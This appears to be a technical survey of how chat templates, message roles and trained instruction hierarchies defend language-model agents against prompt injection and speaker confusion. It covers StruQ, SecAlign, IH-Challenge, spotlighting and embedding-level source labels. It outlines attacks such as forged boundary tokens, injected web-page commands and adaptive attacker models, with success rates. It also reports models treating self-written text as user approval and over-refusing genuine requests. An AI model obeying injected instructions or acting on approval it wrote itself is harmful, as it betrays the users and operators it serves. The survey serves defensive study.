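# Message roles and typed metadata as defences against speaker confusion in language-model systems

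## How separate messages become one sequence of tokens

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and symbols, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next token. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and their input comes from several sources. The company that operates the product writes rules, a person types requests, and search engines and databases return results. The input also includes the model's own earlier replies. Developers label each piece with a *message role*, such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool, to identify its kind of source. *Speaker confusion* occurs when a model, or the software around it, treats text as coming from the wrong source.

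Roles matter because they carry *privilege*, the authority a source's instructions have over the model's behaviour. An operator's rule should normally override a user's request, and text on a web page should have no authority. Engineers have tried to make the role labels reliable by training models to obey them, by building them into the model's input, and by enforcing them in software outside the model. All of this work is needed because the model receives the labels as tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

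*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces roles back to the way people typed prompts for GPT-3. That model, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to an arithmetic problem with another one. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, because the model had learned from written dialogue what usually follows such labels. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI moved the labels into software as structural tags that users could no longer change. A tool role followed, at first for the results of simple function calls and later for nearly everything an agent takes in from outside, along with a separate role for the model's reasoning. Each addition met an immediate engineering need, and nobody planned the set as a whole.

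### One exchange, from list to sequence

A developer who calls a chat model normally sends a list of message objects, each with a role and some content, rather than a token sequence. A *chat template* is the rule that joins these messages into a single sequence. It marks message boundaries and roles with *special tokens*, which are reserved vocabulary items that ordinary typed text should never produce. Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, explains in *Templates for Chat Models* that the template is needed because language models, even those tuned for chat, work on linear sequences and have no built-in handling of roles.

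OpenAI has published one such template in full, called harmony, because outsiders need it to run the company's open gpt-oss models. Its guide uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The developer's list starts with three messages. The first is a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and how hard it should reason. The second is a developer message, which holds what most people would call the system prompt. In this example, it tells the model to use a friendly tone and defines the weather functions it may call. The third is the user's question.

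The template writes every message as a start marker, a header, a marker that closes the header, the content and an end marker. For a user's question, the header is the word "user" and the content is the question itself. After the last message, the template adds only a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues the sequence from there.

The model first writes its reasoning as a message in the "analysis" channel. It then writes an assistant message in the "commentary" channel, with a header that gives the weather function as recipient and JSON as the data type. The message contains {"location":"San Francisco"} and ends with a special token reserved for tool calls. When the model writes that token, the *harness* (the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its state) stops generation and runs the function. The harness appends the result, {"sunny":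 true, "temperature": 20}, as a new message with the function's name in place of a role in the header. It then adds another start marker and "assistant", and runs the model on the whole sequence again. This time the model writes its answer in the "final" channel and ends with a token that means it is done.

The role names are ordinary text. In a sample that OpenAI prints as raw token numbers, the start marker is 200006, a number reserved for that purpose, while the word "assistant" just after it is 173781, an ordinary vocabulary entry. The word works as a label only because it follows the start marker. Role labels are therefore reliable only if nothing except the template, and the model in its own turn, can produce that marker.

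The harness also edits the record between turns. OpenAI tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way. It also tells them to replace the "done" token with a normal end marker before they store the reply. The model has no other record of the conversation, so if the harness rewrites a past reply, the model receives only the rewritten version.

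### Typed tags and raw strings

Suppose a user types the exact characters of the start marker, followed by the name of a more privileged role. If the software encodes those characters as ordinary text, they become several tokens (a bracket, a word, another bracket) inside the user's message. Developers call this sanitising, and Ye and colleagues give it as the reason why a user of a hosted chatbot cannot add a real role tag by typing one. If the software instead converts the characters to the marker's reserved number, the user's message ends there and a new one begins under whatever role the user typed.

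The second outcome produces a sequence identical, token for token, to one in which the operator really wrote that message. The same input gives the same output probabilities, so training cannot teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

A developer can easily let user text pass as a message boundary by joining template markers and user text into one string before sending it to the tokenizer, the program that converts characters into token numbers. If the user has typed a marker, its characters are the same as those of the template's marker, so the tokenizer cannot tell them apart. It is safer to encode each message's content as ordinary text first and then insert the boundary tokens by number. This stops user text from producing real boundary tokens, but a model may still respond to text that resembles a tag.

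Joining messages as raw text can also cause errors without an attacker. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that different teams built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses markers around each user message and none before the reply, while the other uses a tag naming each speaker. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong tokens. Duplicated special tokens also hurt performance. Developers can easily produce them by applying the template and tokenizing in separate steps, because some tokenizers add their own markers at the start and end. If the developer leaves off the closing "assistant" header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

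The crudest way to combine text from different sources is to join it without markers. A developer pastes the operator's rules, the user's request and a fetched web page into one user message. The model then receives all three labelled as user text, without the developer's information about where each came from.

### How the vendors label tools and participants

The main commercial interfaces represent tool results differently. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes two of them. The older Chat Completions interface gives the result a tool role, while the newer Responses interface treats it as an item with a type and no role. Developers must use the Responses interface for tool calling with GPT-6 Astra.

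Anthropic puts tool results under the user role, unlike interfaces that have a special tool role (*Handle tool calls*, April 2026 version). The results must come directly after the call and before any other text in their message. One "user" message can therefore contain a web page followed by the person's next request, distinguished only by block type.

Google did something similar in its older generateContent interface, judging by sample code from APIYI, a third-party guide. Its newer Interactions interface replaces chat roles with typed steps such as user_input, thought, function_call and model_output. API Evangelist, a blog about programming interfaces, reported in June 2026 that Google still fully supports the old format but will add its frontier agent features only to the new one. Sample code in Schmid's *Getting started with the Gemini Interactions API* sends a function's result back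 to the model as a function_result step.

| Interface | How the developer sends a tool result | What ties it to the call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | message with role "tool" | tool_call_id |
| OpenAI, Responses | item of type function_call_output, no role | call_id |
| Anthropic, Messages | tool_result block inside a message with role "user" | tool_use_id |
| Google, generateContent (as APIYI shows it) | function_response part under role "user" | function name |
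| Google, Interactions (as Schmid shows it) | function_result step | call_id and function name |

Labels for participants are less detailed. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the Responses interface, lists four message roles (user, assistant, system and developer) and gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's. It describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". This is only a presumption because a developer can put any text under the assistant role, and people do so on purpose when they write the opening of a reply for the model to continue.

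None of these roles separates one user from another. Chat Completions had an optional name field for that, but the Responses interface dropped it. In *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API*, Ignatiev asked on OpenAI's developer forum how to keep several users apart, or several assistant personas such as a planner and a critic. Another developer replied that typing a sender's name in front of each message works, but that the model won't treat the name as fully reliable, because the user could have typed it. The "User:" prefix of 2020 had the same weakness. OpenAI has since added named speakers in a limited form. Its *Multi-agent* describes a test feature for teams of agents in which output items carry an agent name such as "/root".

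### Which fields reach the model

Roles are one kind of *typed metadata*, which means machine-readable fields attached to content, such as its source, data type, sender or trust level. A useful distinction is whether the template turns a field into tokens or only the software can read it.

In harmony, the header contains the role, recipient, channel and data type, so the model receives them all. The model also receives function definitions, which developers pass in a separate parameter but OpenAI injects into the system message and bills as input tokens. Other fields serve the software. For example, OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 key-value pairs to a stored conversation for record-keeping and search. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a reminder that expires when a later user message arrives. The expired reminder stays in the developer's list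 but adds nothing to the model's input, so someone who reads the log afterwards will find a system instruction that the model was no longer receiving.

For many fields, it is harder to tell whether they reach the model, because vendors document the objects that developers send but say little about the resulting token sequence. Call identifiers let the harness match results to requests, but a rendered tool result in harmony includes only the function's name, not the identifier. OpenAI warns that dropping the "phase" field, which separates interim commentary from final answers, can make newer models perform worse. This suggests that the field reaches those models in some form.

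Rendering can also change a message's role label. Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony* compares harmony with a template in the older ChatML style, which places a tool result inside a user turn, between tool-response tags. With such a template, a result that the developer labelled "tool" can reach the model under a user header.

The usefulness of a metadata field depends on whether it stays in the software or reaches the model as tokens. Code can check a trust level that stays in the software, and wording in a web page can't override that check, but the model can't take the level into account. A trust level that reaches the model can guide its behaviour, provided training has taught the model what those tokens mean and the model gives them more weight than the surrounding prose.

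### Three kinds of speaker confusion

**Outside text imitates a trusted source.** In *prompt injection*, text from a low-privilege source gets a model to treat it as an instruction. For example, an agent fetches a web page to summarise it, and the page contains a command to send private files somewhere. The harness correctly places the page under the tool label, but the model acts as though the user had given the command. AI companies train models to resist this by following an *instruction hierarchy*, in which instructions from more privileged roles win when instructions conflict. The training helps but doesn't stop every attack. Ye and colleagues cite a test from May 2026 in which a set of automated attacks still beat Claude Opus 4.5 11% of the time and GPT-5.4 25% of the time. Both models now have successors. People who adapt their attacks as they go would probably have done better than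 the automated set.

**A model can mistake its own text for someone else's, even without an attacker.** Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in Claude, Anthropic's model, which sometimes writes assistant text that sounds like a user's command and then treats it in later turns as a real one. This might only be odd in a chat, but it is dangerous in an agent, because people also approve consequential actions through the user role, and the model can end up acting on approval it wrote itself.

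**Software attaches the wrong label.** The model may then read every label correctly and still obey the wrong party. Until 2026 Anthropic kept operator instructions in a separate field, and in its 2025 documentation it told developers that there was no "system" role for input messages. According to the release notes on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), the company began accepting system messages mid-conversation on 28 May 2026. Anthropic warns developers never to paste tool output, retrieved documents or web content into such a message, because this gives that text the operator's authority. Training models to respect labels more strictly would make this error more harmful.

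In practice, a message's role does not always match its author. When a user types something while the model is still busy with tools, Anthropic suggests that on most models the developer relay it in a system message that says the user sent it. The message then has the operator's role, and only its wording identifies the user as the source. Two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, are exceptions. Anthropic trained them to resist injection through tool results, and they can mistake a genuine system message placed right after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it. For these models, the user's words go in the user message, directly after the tool output.

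## Training models to obey role labels

Whether a model should follow an instruction often depends on more than the instruction's role label. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot set up by its operator as a car salesman. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, even though the operator never mentioned Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should carry on selling cars. Both messages have the user role, so software that checks only the label can't tell them apart. The system has to judge whether the user's request is compatible with the operator's instructions, which language models are good at.

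This is the strongest argument for relying on training, but there are also practical ones. Hosted interfaces stop users from producing real boundary tokens, so as long as the harness labels text correctly, the model receives the right label and only has to learn to use it. Developers who call a trained model need no extra software, and the defence adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

### Separating the prompt from the data

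*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection as a new case of an old security problem. Databases used to accept commands and user-supplied values in a single string, so an attacker could write a value that the database would run as a command. Developers fixed this by passing the command and the values separately. *StruQ* applies the same fix to language models. The developer submits the prompt and the data as two inputs, and the model learns to follow only the instructions in the prompt.

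Software called the front end joins the two inputs and marks the start of each with special tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that spells out one of these markers. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one marker can bring together the two halves of another.

The team then fine-tuned the model (trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). Half of the examples were ordinary. In a quarter, the team added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake reply and fake boundary markers before the added instruction, so that the original task looked finished. The target answer was always a response to the genuine prompt alone. They left examples with no data part unchanged.

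On two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, the best hand-written attacks succeeded 96% of the time before this training and at most 2% afterwards. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated attacks that tailor the injection to each case succeeded much more often. The strongest, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective text, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

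*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, where $x$ is an input that contains an injection and $y_w$ is the desired answer. This makes the desired answer more likely, but doesn't directly make the attacker's preferred answer less likely. In a classifier with a few categories, raising the probability of the right category usually lowers the probability of the wrong ones. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different answers of length $L$, so the desired answer can gain probability while the attacker's loses little.

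SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For any answer $y$ to the input $x$, let

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The quantity $r(y)$ therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the log probability of that answer. SecAlign minimises

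$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The new term $y_l$ is the undesired answer, which follows the injection. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the difference between the two answers, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so $r$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log(1/2)$, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the good answer's log probability unchanged and lowers the bad one's by 30. The difference is then 30, which $\beta$ scales to 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05. The frozen copy also keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

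To make each preference pair, the team took two examples from a public dataset and added the second one's instruction to the first one's data. The normal answer to the first example became $y_w$, and the normal answer to the second became $y_l$, so nobody had to write attacks or judge answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. The test was easy to score because the injection only had to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. Real attacks on agents aim at actions and can take many forms.

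### From two channels to a chain of command

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore every instruction in the data. That suits a summariser, but a chatbot has to follow its users' instructions most of the time. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. They proposed three levels of privilege: system messages, then user messages, then third-party content such as tool results. (An illustration in their paper also ranks the model's own outputs, between the user and the tools.)

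In this scheme, a lower-level instruction is *aligned* if it fits the goals and limits set by higher-level instructions, and the model should follow it. Other instructions are *misaligned*, including those that contradict the operator and those that are only off the subject, such as asking a car-salesman chatbot about the Navier–Stokes equation. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

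Each type of instruction needed its own training data. For aligned instructions, the team split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as though the lower-level instruction weren't there. The team simply counted every instruction in browsing or tool results as misaligned. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a second model to write injections into search results. They then taught the main model to answer as if the results contained no injections.

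The team deliberately left several kinds of attack out of the training data, including jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) and injections through tools other than browsing. They compared the trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on the kinds of attack left out of training. The second figure is better evidence that the training generalised. Training also worked far better than a system message that explained the hierarchy. However, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

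OpenAI now sets out its policy as a "chain of command" in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy in the document, and every instruction a model receives, has an authority level. Developers and users can't override the hard rules, which sit at the "root" and "system" levels and are mostly prohibitions. A larger set of defaults, also written by OpenAI, ranks below developers' and users' instructions. For example, a hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the default against abuse.

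Under the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), models should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI last described changes to the document on 18 August 2026, in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and listed none to the chain of command. The company has also added a developer role between system and user, which makes four levels with tools at the bottom.

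### What models learn instead of roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raised the main objection to trained defences in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. In the work on these defences, hostile instructions appeared only in the low-privilege part of the input, in both training and testing, so a model could do well by learning what attacks look like, without using the role at all.

They first checked this on a GPT-3.5 model that they had fine-tuned using data based on Wallace and colleagues' method. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made such a request. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to drop its restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. A model that uses roles should still refuse when the sentence is in the user's message, but be much more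 willing to comply when it is in the system message, because the operator has then lifted the restriction. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the sentence in the user's message and 99.2% with it in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. Hierarchy training had made the model *less* sensitive to roles. The training was a reconstruction of OpenAI's method, though, and OpenAI's own model might have done better.

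For their main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any attacks, using about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either data or an instruction. In one, the system message is an instruction to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right answer is "Hypothetical", and a model that discusses immortality instead has treated data as an instruction. When the researchers then tested the model on real attacks, the share of correct responses on one set rose from 10% to 90%, an apparent success.

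The researchers then swapped the system and user texts and left everything else unchanged. The model gave largely the same outputs. It had learned to obey certain types of task, whichever role they came under. Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed much of this, and correct responses to attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 96%.

The model still relied on another shortcut. When the researchers put a few harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the operator's main instruction, the model began to obey the user instead. In a simplified test, the first inserted sentences cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences had much less effect after the main instruction. This matters in practice because many developers open their system messages this way.

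The meaning of the added sentences might have caused the failure, so the researchers varied distance alone. In one version, they inserted empty tokens. In another, they changed only the *position IDs*, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence. In both versions, the farther the main instruction was from the start, the less likely the model was to treat it as privileged. They attribute this to the model giving special status to the first few tokens and treating everything after them, whether from operator or user, as equal.

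Wang and colleagues accept that more varied training data can remove a known shortcut, but they expect new ones to replace it. They attribute this to the prompt format, in which role labels appear only at message boundaries and, in a short prompt, little else distinguishes a system token from a user token. They therefore leave a gap in the position IDs between the two messages. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets $k+1+d$ instead of $k+1$, and the tokens within each message keep their order. They fine-tuned Llama with $d=512$ and Gemma-2-9B with $d=256$, using the original examples without the swapped ones.

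On attempts to extract the system prompt, Llama's share of correct responses rose from 33% under ordinary fine-tuning to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. The gains were smaller against attempts to talk the model into granting access (from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma), and on one set of attacks Llama did slightly worse. Ordinary performance did not suffer. Fine-tuning the boundary tokens themselves helped much less, which suggests that a role signal works better when every token carries it. Segment embeddings, which add a role-specific vector to each token, use the same idea.

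These were small models that learned from a few thousand examples with only two roles, so the results might not apply to larger ones. But *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Llama-3.3-70B. SecAlign had always placed its injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model gave no response to some genuine requests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, it completed only 15.5% of tasks without any attack. When trained with about half of the injections at the start of the data, it completed 84.5%, and attacks succeeded only 1.9% of the time.

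This failure would not have been visible from the attack figures alone, because a model that does nothing also follows no injected instructions. The two smaller Claude models that can ignore genuine system messages err in the same direction.

### Attacks generated during training

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign almost every time. It cited earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only attacks optimised afresh during training produced real robustness.

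OpenAI took that approach in IH-Challenge, a training set it released in March 2026. Nasr co-wrote the accompanying paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), *IH-Challenge*. The design also addresses three problems described in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). A model may break a rule because the rule is too complicated, which looks the same as failing to respect privilege. A second model used to judge the answers can make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit. And a model can score well by refusing everything.

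Guo and colleagues define the right behaviour in terms of sets of responses. Let $B_0$ contain every possible response, and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If the user asks for the PIN, the model cannot follow both, so it should follow the system message and disregard the user's request.

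Taken literally, the formula also discards a user's entire message if one part of it is forbidden, so if someone asks for the PIN in French, the request for French is ignored too. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a finer rule, in which each instruction stays active unless a more privileged one conflicts with it. Its definition of conflict includes any action beyond what the more privileged principals (the people or organisations the agent works for) have authorised. Agents need this broad definition because an injected task can go well beyond the user's request without contradicting it.

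Each IH-Challenge task has a privileged instruction, an empty slot for a less privileged message and a short Python program that grades the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi", outputting valid JSON or not revealing a PIN. Harder tasks combine two to six of them or ask the model to pick out a piece of information and report it in a strict format. A language model drafted the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The team kept a task only if its grader sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed the tasks by hand. To guard against over-refusal, some tasks contain a request that looks forbidden but is allowed, for example because the system message says the password isn't confidential. Refusing such a request counts as a failure.

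While the main model trains, a second model with no safety training fills the empty slot. It proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the main model, sees whether the grader passes the response, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The main model then produces several responses to the final message and learns from their grades. The attacking model doesn't change, but its messages get harder because they have to work on a main model that keeps improving.

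The team trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 (higher is better) on public and internal tests that differ from the training tasks.

| Benchmark | Roles in conflict | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Password (protect a password) | system, user | 0.99 | 0.99 |
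| Gandalf Password | developer, user | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game) | system, user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust | developer, user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | system, user | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | system, user | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| System IFEval | system, user | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Tutor Jailbreak (withhold a maths answer) | system, user | 0.96 | 0.99 |
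| Tutor Jailbreak | developer, user | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | system, user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | system, developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's multi-turn conversations | developer, user | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The model improved at prioritizing system or developer messages over user messages, but not at prioritizing system messages over developer messages. On prompt injection, its score rose from 0.44 to perfect on an internal OpenAI test and from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues warned against trusting that kind of evidence.

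The training also made written safety rules more effective. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

To check for over-refusal, the researchers changed the privileged instruction in tasks from IH-Challenge and TensorTrust so that the request was allowed. GPT-5-Mini-R scored 1.00 on the IH-Challenge tasks, up from 0.79, though it had trained on similar tasks. On TensorTrust, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.90. When the researchers left the over-refusal tasks out of training, average robustness was slightly higher, at 0.957 against 0.941. But the score on the over-refusal checks fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

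Even the full version still lost some quality. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but the share of its ordinary chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

These checks partly address Wang and colleagues' concern. A model that refused whenever it saw the word "password" would fail them, so GPT-5-Mini-R must take the content of the privileged instruction into account. But the checks don't show that it uses the role to decide which instruction is privileged. Testing that would require putting the same sentence in different roles, as Wang and colleagues did.

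Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. For most combinations of model and task type, successful attackers shared a $510 bounty. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. When a second copy of the model checked each response for violations, the figure fell to 7.1%. A single attempt against GPT-5-Mini-R had only about a 0.4% chance of working, but people made 52 attempts per task on average, so an attacker who can keep trying has much better odds than that.

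The researchers also kept GPT-5-Mini-R fixed and trained an attacking model against it by reinforcement learning. The attacks rarely worked at first but succeeded more often as training went on, though the second copy slowed their progress. A released model is in much the same position, because attackers can keep learning while its weights stay the same.

Other developers' models vary more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system and user messages that made conflicting demands about format, wording or style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others the role made no difference. Within Google's Gemma-4 family, the system role had more influence in larger models.

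Researchers are also extending the training to cases that earlier methods left out. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) covers five levels of privilege, up from three or four in earlier published methods, and penalises more serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) addresses conflicts between messages that set different goals, which existing training sets lack and current models handle poorly. These conflicts matter for prompt injection because an injected instruction often gives an agent a new task.

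## Marking the source on every token

The gap that Wang and colleagues put in the position IDs marks a token's role only indirectly, so the next step is to label each token explicitly with its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give two reasons why tags at message boundaries may be too weak. Only a few tokens in a chat template carry information about privilege, so the signal may fade over a long input, such as a novel to be summarised. The tags are also tokens that an attacker can discover and misuse.

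A deeper problem lies in the model's first step, which replaces each token number with an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The table has one row per token, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the operator's rules as in a stranger's email. The model has to infer the word's source from the surrounding tokens.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this in mathematical terms. Suppose someone sees one vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of vectors from the two kinds of text, even the best guesser will be wrong with probability

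$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no vector can come from both. Ordinary embeddings overlap heavily. Across three tokenizers, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. If every token had one vector for trusted text and another for untrusted text, and the two sets shared no vectors, TV would be 1 and the error 0. Any single token would then reveal its source, whatever words an attacker chose.

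### Marks inside the text

Developers can achieve some of this without changing the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) compare prompt injection to a weakness of early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice. People imitated the tones to make free calls, and telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers saw no straightforward way to do that with existing language models, so they marked the untrusted text instead.

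In *datamarking*, software replaces every space in an untrusted document with an unusual character. The system message explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in the document. A second method, *encoding*, converts the whole document to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can decode base64.

The team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attacks worked 50% to 60% of the time. Markers at the start and end of the document cut this rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not visibly lower scores on four standard language tests. With encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at its tasks because it made decoding errors, while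 GPT-4 mostly handled the encoded text.

An attacker who knows the method can evade the simplest version of datamarking by writing text without spaces, which then carries no marks. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest placing the marks at random points and choosing a new marker for each request. Five characters drawn from a set of 20 give $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible markers. Encoding has a similar weakness if the software uses a simple letter-substitution cipher, because an attacker can write nonsense that the cipher turns into a readable instruction.

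Even a secret marker, though, depends on a sentence in the prompt to explain it to the model, and the marker is still sent in the same channel as the text.

### Changing the embeddings

Wu and colleagues put the source into the embedding itself. Their method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), adds a second lookup table with one row per source:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

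Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its source (the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output). Training adjusts the four source vectors along with the rest of the model. The idea comes from BERT, an earlier language model that used such vectors to distinguish two pieces of text.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the software takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair through 90 degrees:

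$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

A separate embedding table for data would have doubled the size of that part of the model and needed a lot of labelled training text. The rotation adds no parameters. It also preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them, so the model can reuse much of what it learned about how words relate. Of the angles the team tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best results.

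For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the embedding of "send" is (3, 1). Suppose ISE has learned the vectors (0.2, 0) for instructions and (−0.5, 1) for data.

| Method | "send" in an instruction | "send" in data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| ISE | (3.2, 1) | (2.5, 2) |
| ASIDE | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The two ASIDE vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. ISE shifts every data word by the same vector relative to its instruction version, here (−0.7, 1), so the label makes little difference if this shift is small compared with the embeddings. ASIDE's 90-degree rotation moves each embedding by about 1.4 times its own length.

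Other methods learn a different change for each token. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds token-level shifts to the uniform shift used in ISE. *DRIP* (2025) trains an editing function to move the vectors of data away from those of instructions while preserving the data's meaning.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input loses its force as the text passes through the model's layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. Their method, AIR, therefore adds a source vector at the start of every layer and once more after the last:

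$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

In this formula, $x_{ij}$ is the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and $S_j$ is that layer's own table. If the first layer turns the data version of "send" into (2, 4), and the second layer's vector for data is (1, −1), the second layer processes their sum, (3, 3). For Llama-3.1-8B with three privilege levels, the tables contain 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers, about 0.4 million, which makes the model 0.005% larger. Kariyappa and Suh cite the way models represent word order as a precedent. Early models added position information only at the input, and later ones do better by using it in every layer.

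In all three methods, the software passes the model a source label with each token. An email's sender controls the tokens but not their labels. If the tokenizer wrongly turns a marker typed in the email into a real boundary token, ASIDE still rotates that token's vector because it arrived as data, so the model can distinguish it from a genuine one.

This protection depends on where the labels come from. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* combines ISE with boundary tokens and works out each token's label by parsing those boundaries. If the parser accepted a forged boundary, the tokens after it would get the wrong label.

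### Measuring separation

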